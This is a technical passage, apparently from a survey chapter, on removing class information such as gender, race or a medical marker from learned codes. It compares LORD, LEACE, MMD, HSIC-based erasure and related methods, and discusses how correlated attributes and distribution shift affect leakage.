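An adversary can penalise only the class information it can currently detect, and it has to adapt whenever the encoder changes the codes. Some methods avoid this problem by limiting what z can hold. Others measure directly from the codes how much their distribution differs between classes. Several of these methods also work on codes from an already trained encoder, without retraining it.

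### Learning the codes without an encoder

LORD, the method of Gabbay and Hoshen, begins with a lookup table instead of encoders. The table holds one vector of 256 numbers for each class, which serves as s, and one vector of 128 numbers for each training image, which serves as z. The image vectors start out random. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Look up the class vector and the image vector for each image in a batch, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every number in the image vector.
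2. Let the decoder draw an image from the two vectors.
3. Change the decoder and both vectors to lower the reconstruction loss plus 0.001 times the squared length of the image vector.

All sevens share one class vector, s, so s cannot encode the slant of any particular seven. It gives the decoder no more information about an image than the label would.

The noise and the length penalty discourage storing anything in z, although no term in the loss measures leakage. The decoder can tell two image vectors apart only if the distance between them is large compared with the noise, and the penalty discourages long vectors. Since the decoder already gets the class from s, a second copy in z would use capacity without improving the reconstructed image.

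The amount of noise has to be held constant. When Gabbay and Hoshen instead had an encoder set it under a Kullback–Leibler penalty, as Zheng and Sun do, 126 of the 128 numbers in the representation became pure noise. The other two had large averages and very little noise, so they could still carry a lot of information.

A new image has no entry in the table. Searching for the best s and z for that image alone works badly, because no other image shares its s, so s can absorb the content. Gabbay and Hoshen therefore add a second stage, in which they train two encoders to match the vectors in the table and to produce codes from which the decoder can rebuild the image. These encoders also work on classes absent from training.

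Gabbay and Hoshen tested LORD by training classifiers to predict the class from z. They compared it with two adversarial methods, DrNet and a method by Szabó and colleagues, and two non-adversarial methods, ML-VAE and Cycle-VAE. On Cars3D, which contains computer-drawn images of 183 car models from 96 viewpoints, the class was the car model. On SmallNORB, a collection of toy photographs, the class was the combination of toy, lighting and camera height, and on CelebA it was the person.

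| Method | Adversary? | Cars3D | SmallNORB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and colleagues | Yes | 91% | 36% | 9% |
| DrNet | Yes | 26% | below 1% | 3% |
| ML-VAE | No | 77% | 90% | 17% |
| Cycle-VAE | No | 8% | 27% | 14% |
| LORD | No | below 1% | below 1% | below 1% |
| Guessing | – | below 1% | below 1% | below 1% |

LORD did best overall, but the table does not show that adversarial training explains the difference. DrNet, which uses an adversary, did as well as LORD on SmallNORB, and ML-VAE leaked heavily without one. The comparison also left out the method of Hadad and colleagues.

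An accuracy "below 1%" is also weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because there are so many classes. If the classifier chose among the 163 cars in the training set, guessing would be right 0.6% of the time. Its accuracy could be just under 1% even if each z ruled out about 60 of the cars, which would leak about 0.7 of the 7.3 bits needed to identify the car.

Gabbay and Hoshen then changed one part of LORD at a time on Cars3D:

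| Version | Class from z | Content from s |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | below 1% | 1% |
| No noise or length penalty | 10% | 1% |
| Ordinary encoder for z, fixed noise | 22% | 1% |
| Ordinary encoder for z, Kullback–Leibler penalty | 93% | 1% |
| Ordinary encoders for both codes, fixed noise | 92% | 97% |
| No second stage | 11% | 50% |

An ordinary encoder for z leaked the class in 22% of cases, even with the same noise and shared class vectors. Gabbay and Hoshen attribute the difference to initialization. Randomly initialized image vectors contain no class information, so training only has to avoid adding any, but the output of a randomly initialized encoder already depends on the image, and therefore on the class, so training has to remove that information.

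The training losses support this explanation. The version with an encoder for z reached a total loss of 13.34, slightly lower than the full method's 13.94, but leaked far more class information. Minimising the loss therefore does not necessarily produce the code with less class information. LORD's success depends on where training starts and how it proceeds, and no theorem guarantees that it will work on other data. It also needed about twice as many training iterations as an encoder.

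### Linear erasure

When the codes come from a finished network, such as a language model, editing them is often easier than retraining the network. Linear erasure applies a linear map to every code so that all the classes have the same average code. *LEACE* gives a short proof that this is enough to defeat every linear classifier.

A linear classifier computes its scores as b + Wz, where W holds its weights and b its constants. Let μ_k be the average code of class k. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and the average of a convex function over several points is never lower than its value at their average. This is Jensen's inequality, and it means that within class k,

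average loss ≥ loss at the scores b + Wμ_k.

If every class has the same average code μ, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that outputs b + Wμ for every input. That classifier ignores z, so it can't have a lower loss than always predicting the class frequencies. The linear classifier's loss is at least as high, so the linear classifier can't do better than predicting the class frequencies either.

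Conversely, if the class means differ, some linear classifier has a lower loss than one that ignores z and outputs the class frequencies. For the classifier that ignores z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class k is −π_k(μ_k − μ), where π_k is the frequency of class k, μ_k is the average of its codes, and μ is the average of all the codes. This gradient is nonzero whenever μ_k differs from μ, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss.

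Suppose z is a single number that is 1 or 3 for ones and 0 or 4 for sevens, with all four values equally common. Both classes average 2, so linear erasure would leave z unchanged. A linear classifier that uses z − 2 as its score for "one" has a loss of 0.970 nats, worse than the 0.693 from always answering 50/50, and any other non-zero weight also does worse than 50/50. A linear rule can still be right 75% of the time, and a classifier that computes the distance from 2 makes no errors, because the distance is always 1 for ones and 2 for sevens. As in the earlier example with the product of two signs, the class can be recovered even though the class averages match.

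Many linear maps make the averages equal. LEACE chooses the one that changes the codes least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new codes. It first whitens the codes, which means rescaling and rotating them so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the directions in which the class averages differ and undoes the whitening. With K classes, this removes at most K − 1 directions. For two classes, the three steps reduce to

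r(z) = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the codes. Each code moves along δ by an amount estimated from all of its numbers.

To see what the whitening adds, suppose the code is (y + u, u), where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and u is a slant with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the class. The class averages differ only in the first number. Setting that number to 0 gives (0, u), a mean squared change of 2. LEACE uses the second number to work out how much of the first is slant, subtracts only y, and gives (u, u), a mean squared change of 1. In this case it also removes all the class information, because the class affects only the average.

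Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, describe a simpler relative of LEACE that deletes the directions in which the codes and labels vary together most. They tested it on vectors for 15,000 words, half associated with men and half with women. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 50.2% after the method deleted two directions. The vectors also scored slightly better than before on tests of whether similar words have similar vectors. However, Shao and colleagues note that the method does not remove non-linear information about gender.

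LEACE makes linear classifiers fail on the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that this failure therefore provides no evidence about new data. If a neural network then processes the edited codes, its non-linear layers may also be able to use any class information that remains. The LEACE paper therefore proposes applying the method at every layer of a language model in turn, which it calls concept scrubbing.

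### Matching whole distributions

Independence requires the codes of different classes to have the same distribution, not just the same average. One measure of the difference between two distributions is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a kernel, a function that gives two codes a similarity close to 1 if they are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. Let A be the average similarity between two random codes from the first class, B the same for the second class, and C the average similarity between a code from one class and a code from the other. Then

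MMD² = A + B − 2C.

If the classes have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only in that case. When one class has codes 1 and 3 and the other has codes 0 and 4, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives A = 0.568, B = 0.500 and C = 0.309. MMD² is then 0.450, so MMD detects the difference that linear erasure misses.

In *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity*, Colombo, Staerman and colleagues (2022) use measures like this while training an encoder. They replace the adversary's loss with the measured difference between the two classes in each batch. The formula has no weights to train, so unlike an adversary, it doesn't need updating as the encoder changes. On tweets and other social media text, they report a better trade-off between accuracy and leakage than with adversaries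 or trained estimators of mutual information.

Two of the four measures they tried, the Jeffrey divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance, assume that each class has a Gaussian distribution whose dimensions are unrelated, so they depend only on the mean and variance of each number in the code. In the exclusive-or code, these are the same for both classes, so both measures are zero even though the class can be read without error. The other two, MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence, do not make this assumption, but computing them requires comparing every pair of codes in a batch.

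*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* applies MMD to codes from a finished encoder. Its method, LEOPARD, uses gradient descent to find an orthogonal projection that minimizes the MMD between the classes. The projection keeps r directions of the code and deletes the rest. The user chooses r, and a lower r removes more class information but also more of everything else. The paper reports that LEOPARD had difficulty removing strong linear signals, and that running LEACE first fixed this.

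A projection preserves only the part of a distance between codes that lies in the directions it keeps, although the paper presents it as a way to preserve distances. It can also delete content unnecessarily. In the example where one class has the values 1 and 3 and the other has 0 and 4, a projection can only keep the number or delete it. A non-linear map can instead record whether the number is below or above 2. This bit carries no information about the class, and together with the class it determines the original number exactly.

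### Penalising dependence with kernels

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), described earlier as a test, can also serve as a training loss. The simplest way to use kernels is to map the codes into a much larger set of non-linear features and apply linear erasure to those features, as Shao and colleagues do in an extension of their method. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* explains that this defeats classifiers that are linear in those features, but a classifier that applies a further non-linear function to them may still find the class.

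Obliviator instead trains a new encoder so that the HSIC between its output and the label is small. With a suitable kernel, a true HSIC of zero would defeat every classifier. The method works in rounds of two steps:

1. Train an encoder on the current codes to lower the HSIC between its output and the class label. The loss also rewards a high HSIC between its output and the original codes, the current codes and, if available, the labels of a useful task.
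2. Find functions of the encoder's output that vary as closely as possible with the same things the loss rewards, allowing only functions with zero covariance with the class label. Their values are the codes for the next round.

The rounds continue until classifiers trained on the codes are barely more accurate than always guessing the largest class. The gradual approach is meant to preserve more of the useful information, because minimising one HSIC while maximising others in a single step can easily discard weak but useful signals.

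Because HSIC depends on the kernel and on the scale of the codes, Simai and colleagues object to using a high value as a sign that the new codes have kept the information in the old ones. They use HSIC only to remove the class and rely on a decoder to keep the rest. Their loss is

L_rec + λ · HSIC(z, y),

where the decoder receives z and the label. This is the two-branch system of earlier sections, with the label as s and HSIC in place of the adversary. The input here is a language model's code for a text instead of an image.

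Their theorem from the first section justifies this loss. It shows that exact reconstruction and independence together let z keep as much information as possible. They also cover imperfect reconstruction. If the mean squared error is ε, someone with z and the label can recover the rest of the input with a mean squared error of at most L²ε. L, which is unknown for real codes, measures how much a small change in the input can change the recovered content. This bound concerns what z keeps, and it holds even if z leaks the class.

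Swapping the class can fail even when reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the class. Suppose one class contains the inputs 1 and 3, and the other contains 0 and 4. If the encoder sends 1 and 0 to the code A, and 3 and 4 to the code B, changing the class of a 1 gives a 0, which is on the same side of the centre. If it instead sends 1 and 4 to A, and 3 and 0 to B, z is just as independent of the class and the decoder can still rebuild every input, but changing the class of a 1 gives a 4, which is on the other side. Neither an adversary nor HSIC would penalise the second encoder for this.

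Simai and colleagues rule it out by assuming that no rearrangement of the styles leaves their distribution unchanged. They call the assumption mild, and it holds for a list of styles that all have different frequencies. It fails for a style that varies continuously, such as slant, because exchanging the leftmost slants for the rightmost, and so on down the ranking, leaves the distribution unchanged. This may matter little in practice. In a simulation with Gaussian styles, which violate the assumption, the mean squared error of their swapped outputs was 0.011, compared with 1.530 for leaving the input unchanged.

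An encoder could lower HSIC by shrinking its codes, so Simai and colleagues scale every code to length 1 before computing HSIC. This scaling also prevents HSIC from detecting class information stored in a code's length, so anyone who uses the method should scale the final codes the same way or check whether their lengths reveal the class.

### How well the non-linear methods work

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* and Simai and colleagues both tested their methods on codes of short biographies from BERT, an older language model. The label to remove was gender, and the useful task was to predict which of 28 professions the person had. In the table, the first four rows come from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* and the last three from Simai and colleagues. FaRM and KRaM are earlier non-linear methods that spread out the codes within each class.

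| Codes | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with 150 directions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Reconstruction and HSIC | about 56% | about 74% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time. At similar levels of leakage, combining reconstruction with HSIC kept much more information about professions than the other methods, and it didn't use profession labels. It also kept more than Obliviator on codes from three other language models. The two groups of results are not strictly comparable because Simai and colleagues used a larger classifier to test for leakage. They also reported the best of five training runs for each method,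 so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

LEOPARD was less successful at removing race from tweets. With 15 directions, a classifier could still predict race with 57.2% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for FaRM and KRaM. Accuracy on sentiment was 70.2%, compared with 73.9%. The paper attributes this to the limits of a linear map, which may have to delete many directions to remove a label that the codes represent non-linearly.

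In Obliviator's own experiments, the best earlier methods left the accuracy of predicting gender or race 8 to 14 points above the share of the largest class, while Obliviator brought it close to that share. How much useful information is lost depends on the original codes. When given profession labels, Obliviator removed gender from the codes of DeepSeek, a larger language model, with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. The paper concludes that much of the conflict between removing the class and keeping useful information comes from how a particular model arranges its codes, though correlation between the class and the useful content also forces some loss.

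The results do not show that any of these codes is independent of the label. Simai and colleagues tested their own codes for this directly, using HSIC on new data with shuffled labels for comparison. They tested 20 separate samples of tweets at each size:

| Codes | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mention task | 20 of 20 dependent | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
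| Erased, mention task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Erased, sentiment task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The codes still depend somewhat on race, although much less than the original codes did. The share of tests that detect dependence rises with the sample size, whereas it would stay at about one in 20 if the codes were independent of race. With 1,000 tweets, the same test would have detected no dependence. A nearest-neighbour classifier also predicted race with 57.3% accuracy on the mention task, where a four-layer network reached only 52.9% and guessing would give about 50%.

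Training to minimise HSIC is at least simpler than training against an adversary, because there is one loss and no second network to keep up to date. On the biographies, 500 passes through the data took about nine minutes on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about 25 minutes for 15 rounds of Obliviator. But estimating HSIC needs large batches, and Simai and colleagues used batches of 16,384 examples.

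### A hybrid that still trains opponents

*Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) returns to auxiliary networks but uses them to make the numbers within a code independent of one another. For each number, one network transforms it and another predicts the transformed value from all the other numbers. Training adjusts both networks to lower the prediction error and the encoder to raise it.

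The transformation distinguishes this method from Schmidhuber's predictability minimisation. Suppose a code has two numbers that give a point's position on a circle centred at the origin, with all positions equally likely. For any height, the point is as likely to be on the left as on the right, so the best prediction of either number from the other is always zero. Schmidhuber's predictors would therefore detect no dependence. But the second number determines the square of the first, so a network that squares the first number reveals the dependence. De Plaen and colleagues prove that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the encoder reaches the best solution only when all the numbers in the code are independent.

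This theorem does not concern the class label. A code whose numbers are all independent could still store the class in one of them and unrelated content in the others. In their own experiment, De Plaen and colleagues trained a network to recognise the shape of objects in computer-drawn scenes, with and without the extra loss. The extra loss raised accuracy on the objects' colour from 16.4% to 98.9%, because the network could no longer fill its code with copies of the shape. Accuracy on shape, the class label here, stayed at 99.9%.

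An ordinary adversary that predicts a class label doesn't need the transformation, because its best prediction is already the full set of class probabilities. The method would be more useful for making s and z independent, since both are continuous. De Plaen and colleagues suggest a similar use, separating what two domains share from what is specific to each, but they have not tested it. The method also relies on trained adversaries, so it can fail when their training lags behind the encoder's.

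### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether an encoder already exists, whether non-linear classifiers must also be unable to predict the class from z, and how much useful information the user can accept losing.

| Is there already an encoder? | Which classifiers must fail? | Acceptable loss of useful information | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, and the aim is to redraw or swap images | Non-linear ones, as far as tests can show | Little, since z has to keep the style | LORD, if images vary less within a class than between classes |
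| No, and the encoder is for a known task | Non-linear ones, as far as tests can show | Anything the task does not need | An MMD or Sinkhorn penalty during training |
| Yes | Linear ones only | Very little | LEACE |
| Yes, and the edit has to be a linear map | Non-linear ones, as far as tests can show | Moderate to large | LEACE, then LEOPARD with as many directions as the leakage tests allow |
| Yes, and the later task is unknown | Non-linear ones, as far as tests can show | Moderate | Reconstruction with an HSIC penalty |
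| Yes, and labels for the later task are available | Non-linear ones, as far as tests can show | Anything the task does not need | Obliviator with task labels, compared with reconstruction and HSIC |
| Yes or no | All classifiers, with proof for the actual codes | Any | None of these methods, so keep the codes private |

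## When class and content are correlated

Some leakage comes from the data and not from a failure of training. Suppose a collection contains equally many sevens and ones, and 80% of the sevens lean to the right but only 20% of the ones do. Let c be 1 for a leaning digit and 0 for an upright one. If z describes slant well enough for someone to recover c, that person can answer "seven" for every leaning digit and "one" for every upright digit, and be right 80% of the time. The leakage is at least

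I(c;y) = H(y) − H(y|c) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

The leakage is at least 0.278 bits, because anyone who has z can work out c, and it can be larger, because z may reveal other things about the digit. A stronger adversary or a higher λ can reduce the leakage below 0.278 bits only by making c unrecoverable from z. The designer therefore has to drop c from z, accept the leakage, or change the goal.

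z can omit c without harming reconstruction. It can instead record whether the slant is usual for the digit, as it is for leaning sevens and upright ones. Because 80% of each class has its usual slant, this z is independent of the digit, and a decoder that also receives the digit can still recover the slant. But if a user changes the class of a leaning seven to "one", the decoder draws an upright one, because ones are usually upright. To get a leaning one, the user needs z to contain c itself, which reveals information about the digit.

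Another weakness of this z is that anyone who can also see the slant can identify the digit. If the digit leans and z indicates that this slant is usual for its class, the digit must be a seven.

### Independence within groups

So far the goal has been overall independence, where the codes of all sevens and all ones follow the same distribution. The other possible goal is independence within groups of inputs that share the same c, which means that the code z satisfies p(z|y,c) = p(z|c) for every class y and every c. Leaning sevens and leaning ones then have the same distribution of codes, and so do upright sevens and upright ones.

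The matching measure of leakage is the conditional mutual information I(z;y|c), which is what z adds for someone who already knows c. The two sources of information add up:

I(z,c;y) = I(c;y) + I(z;y|c).

| What z records | Leakage from z alone | What z adds once c is known |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the digit leans (c) | 0.278 bits | 0 |
| Whether the slant is usual for the digit | 0 | 0.722 bits |
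| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

As the table shows, neither goal implies the other when c and y are correlated. When c and y are independent, a z that meets the within-group goal is also independent of y overall, because both terms on the right of the equation are zero. But a z that is independent of y overall can still fail the within-group goal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives an example in which c and y are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If z is 0 when c and y agree and 1 when they differ, z alone carries no information about y, but z and c together determine it.

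When c and y are correlated and each has two values, the goals conflict. The paper proves that a z satisfying both carries no information about c. If z meets the within-group goal, any yes-or-no feature of z occurs in the same fraction h₁ of leaning sevens and leaning ones, and in the same fraction h₀ of upright sevens and upright ones. The feature therefore occurs in 0.8h₁ + 0.2h₀ of all sevens and 0.2h₁ + 0.8h₀ of all ones, a difference of 0.6(h₁ − h₀). Overall independence requires this difference to be zero, so h₁ = h₀. Since this holds for every feature, z carries no information about slant.

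With more than two styles, the conflict can be partial. Suppose half the digits in each class are large, and slant is correlated with class only among the small ones. A z that records only size meets both goals, but z still cannot record the slant of the small digits.

### Chest tubes and diagnoses

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines the conflict in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A hospital might share codes of such images to help others learn to detect a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung. The label to remove is whether the image shows a chest tube, since a tube shows that the patient has had treatment. Here c is the diagnosis. The two are strongly correlated, since 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

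The diagnosis alone predicts whether a tube is present with an AUROC of 0.886. The researchers applied standard LEACE and a new variant, TC-LEACE, to the codes. Within each diagnosis, TC-LEACE makes the average code the same with and without a tube. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to detect the tube, and a linear classifier to predict the diagnosis.

| AUROC on new patients | Original codes | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
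|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the code alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

After LEACE, the codes still revealed class information beyond the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the classifier scored 0.771, where a code that added nothing would give 0.5. The overall score from the code alone was 0.804, well below 0.886, but it mixes comparisons within a diagnosis with comparisons between diagnoses. A classifier that ranks patients with different diagnoses poorly can therefore stay below 0.886 even though the codes leak. The overall score also makes TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, although the two leak about equally within a diagnosis.

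LEACE loses so much of the diagnosis because it equalizes the class averages used in the proof. Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages 1 for patients who have one and 0 for the others, with or without a tube. Images with a tube then average 0.88 and images without one average 0.11. To make these averages equal, LEACE has to lower the scores of images with a tube relative to other images with the same diagnosis. As a result, a linear classifier ranked a pneumothorax without a tube above a healthy, tubeless image 81% of the time, but ranked a pneumothorax with a tube above such an image only 61% of the time. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can also use this shift to tell whether there is a tube.

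However, most of the 0.771 has another cause. A linear classifier scored only 0.606 within diagnoses, so much of the leakage was non-linear, which neither form of LEACE targets. To isolate the conflict, the researchers refitted both methods on the exact codes to be released. A linear classifier given the diagnosis then scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The conflict therefore increases leakage, but only modestly here. The study covers only one hospital and one pair of medical labels, and just 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax.

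Weak correlations make little difference. On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, most of them weakly correlated, the overall and within-group scores after LEACE differed by about 0.003 on average. In the most strongly correlated third of pairs, they differed by 0.008 to 0.010.

A third method increased the leakage. It subtracts from each code the part that a regression on the label predicts, which for two classes means subtracting the class average. In the digit example with z = c, the sevens average 0.8 and the ones 0.2. After the subtraction, sevens have the codes 0.2 and −0.8, and ones have 0.8 and −0.2. Both classes average zero, but the four values are all different, so the leakage rises from 0.278 bits to the full 1 bit. On the X-rays, this method raised the within-diagnosis AUROC of non-linear classifiers by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original codes.

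### Choosing and training for a goal

The choice of goal depends partly on what else the holder of z will know. Overall independence protects against someone who has only z, but may fail if that person also gets c from a medical record, a decoded image or a second set of codes. Within-group independence ensures that z adds nothing for someone who knows c, but does not hide what c reveals. Neither protects against all the other data that someone might combine with z.

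One test for within-group leakage is to train two fresh classifiers to predict y, one from c alone and one from c and z, and compare their cross-entropies on new data. The difference estimates I(z;y|c), though, as before, a weak classifier may miss some leakage. Reporting each group separately is best because an average can hide a leak in a rare group.

If the purpose is prediction, the choice also depends on what causes what in the data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that would stay the same if only an unwanted attribute changed. In one example, a model predicts a film's star rating from a review without relying on the genre. The reviewer's opinion and the genre both shape the text, so the predictions have to be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating.

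Another example is predicting how many readers will call a product review helpful, without relying on its tone. The text of the review influences the votes. If tone and votes are linked only through a common cause, such as books attracting both kinder reviews and more generous voters, the predictions have to be independent of tone overall. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong kind of independence may discard more information than necessary. Even the right kind is only a necessary condition, because it compares distributions and cannot show whether the prediction for an individual review would have changed if its tone had been different.

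An image of a digit is like the film review because the digit and the slant both affect how it looks. For a system that has to recognise slant regardless of the digit, the goal should therefore be independence within groups.

Training for this goal requires giving the adversary c along with z, and setting the target for each input to the class frequencies among inputs with the same c. For a leaning digit in the example, the target is 80% "seven" and 20% "one". Akuzawa and colleagues use frequencies of this kind in their target for wearers and activities. Without c as an input, the adversary could completely miss the leak in the two-bit example, because the target is 50/50 in both groups and the best prediction from z alone is also 50/50.

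*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) uses a different adversary. The encoder produces one code per attribute. The adversary tries to distinguish real combinations of codes from combinations made by exchanging codes between images in the same group, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. The paper also proves that two independent codes cannot both fully determine their attributes if the attributes are correlated, because the codes would then share at least as much information as the attributes do. So if s identifies the digit and z identifies a correlated slant, a penalty on dependence between s and z, such as the one Cai and colleagues use, cannot reach zero.

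A small linear problem shows the drawback. The task was to recover two quantities, correlated at 0.8, from noisy measurements. The table gives the share of their variance that each method explained.

| Method | Correlation of 0.8, as in training | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Codes independent overall | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Codes independent within groups | 90.9% | 90.9% |

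Ordinary regression used the correlation to compensate for noise and did worse when the correlation disappeared. Overall independence made the estimates much worse with or without the correlation, while within-group independence made them one point worse with it and no worse without it. Funke and colleagues found a similar benefit on celebrity faces, in a sample where most men smiled and most women did not. An ordinary model misclassified 49% of the unsmiling men, while the within-group method misclassified 25%.

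### A separate code for shared information

CAD-VAE, the four-code fairness model of Ma and colleagues, uses a shared code for the information that smiling and gender have in common. One classifier predicts smiling from the smiling code and the shared code, and another predicts gender from the gender code and the shared code, so neither the smiling code nor the gender code has to hold the common information.

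The shared code could encode both labels by itself, so training includes a loss to discourage this. The smiling classifier receives one image's shared code, paired in turn with smiling codes from other images. Its average prediction should be uncertain if those images come from the whole batch, and confident if they all have the same smiling label. This pushes the prediction to depend partly on the smiling code, rather than on the shared code alone.

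Ma and colleagues' stated aim is for the gender code to add no information about smiling once the shared code is known, and for the smiling code to add none about gender. Their loss leaves out the shared code, because each adversary receives only the gender code or only the smiling code. They justify this by showing that the simpler quantity is a lower bound on the one they want to minimise. As with Slavutsky and colleagues' argument, the weakness is that lowering the bound need not lower the quantity itself. In the two-bit example, the shared code could hold c while the gender code records whether c and smiling agree. The adversary would get no information about smiling from the gender code alone, but the shared and gender codes together would determine whether the person smiles.

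CAD-VAE's results look more like independence within each true label than overall independence. On celebrity faces, it predicted smiling with 92.3% accuracy. Its gap between men and women with the same true label was 0.021, the smallest of the seven methods. Its overall gap in how often it predicted a smile for men and for women was 0.112. The method with the smallest overall gap, 0.051, had an accuracy of 83.9%.

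In images edited with CAD-VAE, replacing the gender code and the shared code together added moustaches to men and make-up to women. The shared code therefore still contains information about gender. CAD-VAE moves correlated information into the shared code, so anyone who wants to hide gender has to withhold both codes.

### Useful features in the wrong code

Requiring strict independence between codes can also put weakly predictive features in the wrong code. In *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) split measurements into a code for predicting a target, such as the strength of concrete, and a code for noise. To make the codes independent, they use an adversary that tries to tell real pairs of codes from shuffled ones. They argue that the encoder then puts only the strongest predictive features in the first code and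 leaves subtle ones, which resemble noise, in the second. They therefore add a second layer that extracts predictive features from the noise code.

Removing the second layer severely lowered performance, which suggests that the noise code held useful features. The independence term isn't necessarily the reason, because Ning and colleagues also reward the noise code for helping to predict the target. This reward is meant to keep the code from filling up with irrelevant noise, but it also encourages the code to hold useful features. Varying the adversary's weight on synthetic data gives more direct evidence. Predictions were stable up to a weight of 1, became much worse above it and failed at 10.

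The benefit of the whole method depended on the amount of training data. With 30 examples of concrete, the method explained about half of the variance in its strength, compared with 27% for the best alternative. With 500 examples, the method explained 82% or 83%, while an ordinary network explained 89%.

Removing class information can also remove styles that resemble class differences. Some of this loss comes from how the network arranges its codes rather than from correlation in the data. Pont and Garth transformed codes so that the unwanted label and the useful task relied less on the same information, and then applied existing erasure methods. This raised accuracy on the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage.

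### Changes after deployment

Class frequencies may differ between training and deployment. If p(x|y) stays the same, so does p(z|y), because the encoder computes z from x. If the codes had exactly the same distribution for every class in training, they still do in deployment, and p(y|z) equals the new class frequencies.

A code with a small leak is less safe, because the leak can grow when the class proportions change. In the first section's stroke example, 75% of the digits were ones, and z leaked 0.091 bits without raising accuracy above the chance level. Strokes were thin in 60% of the ones and 20% of the sevens. If these shares stay the same but ones and sevens become equally common, the leakage rises to 0.125 bits. A classifier can then beat chance by answering "one" for thin strokes and "seven" for thick ones, which is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

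The link between class and style can change too. Suppose z records whether a digit's slant is usual for its class, and the share of ones that lean rises from 20% to 50% in a new collection. Now 80% of the sevens but only 50% of the ones have the slant that used to be usual for their class. The leakage rises from zero to 0.073 bits, and a classifier can identify the digit 65% of the time. This happens even though the encoder has not changed and leaning ones look the same as before.

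Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse this situation for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people in different groups. In the notation used here, p(x|y,c) stays fixed while the frequency of c changes differently in each class. Within-group independence survives because the distributions it compares do not change, but overall independence is generally lost. They prove that a decision can be equally common in two classes both before and after the change only if it carries no information about c or the changes balance out. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) reports a similar conflict in domain adaptation, where the class to remove is the source of the data. If the task labels have different frequencies in two sources, a code that matches the sources both overall and within each task label must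 lose information about the task.

In practice, p(x|y,c) may also change. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions on American patients and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from about 1 point to 13. The Colombian patients were older, and some conditions were more or less common among patients of the same age and sex. The images also differed, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex and diagnosis. The study measured the fairness of predictions, not leakage from a code, but these changes break the assumptions behind both. A leakage test on the original data would not show whether z is safe in the new setting, so the test has to be repeated on labelled data from that setting.
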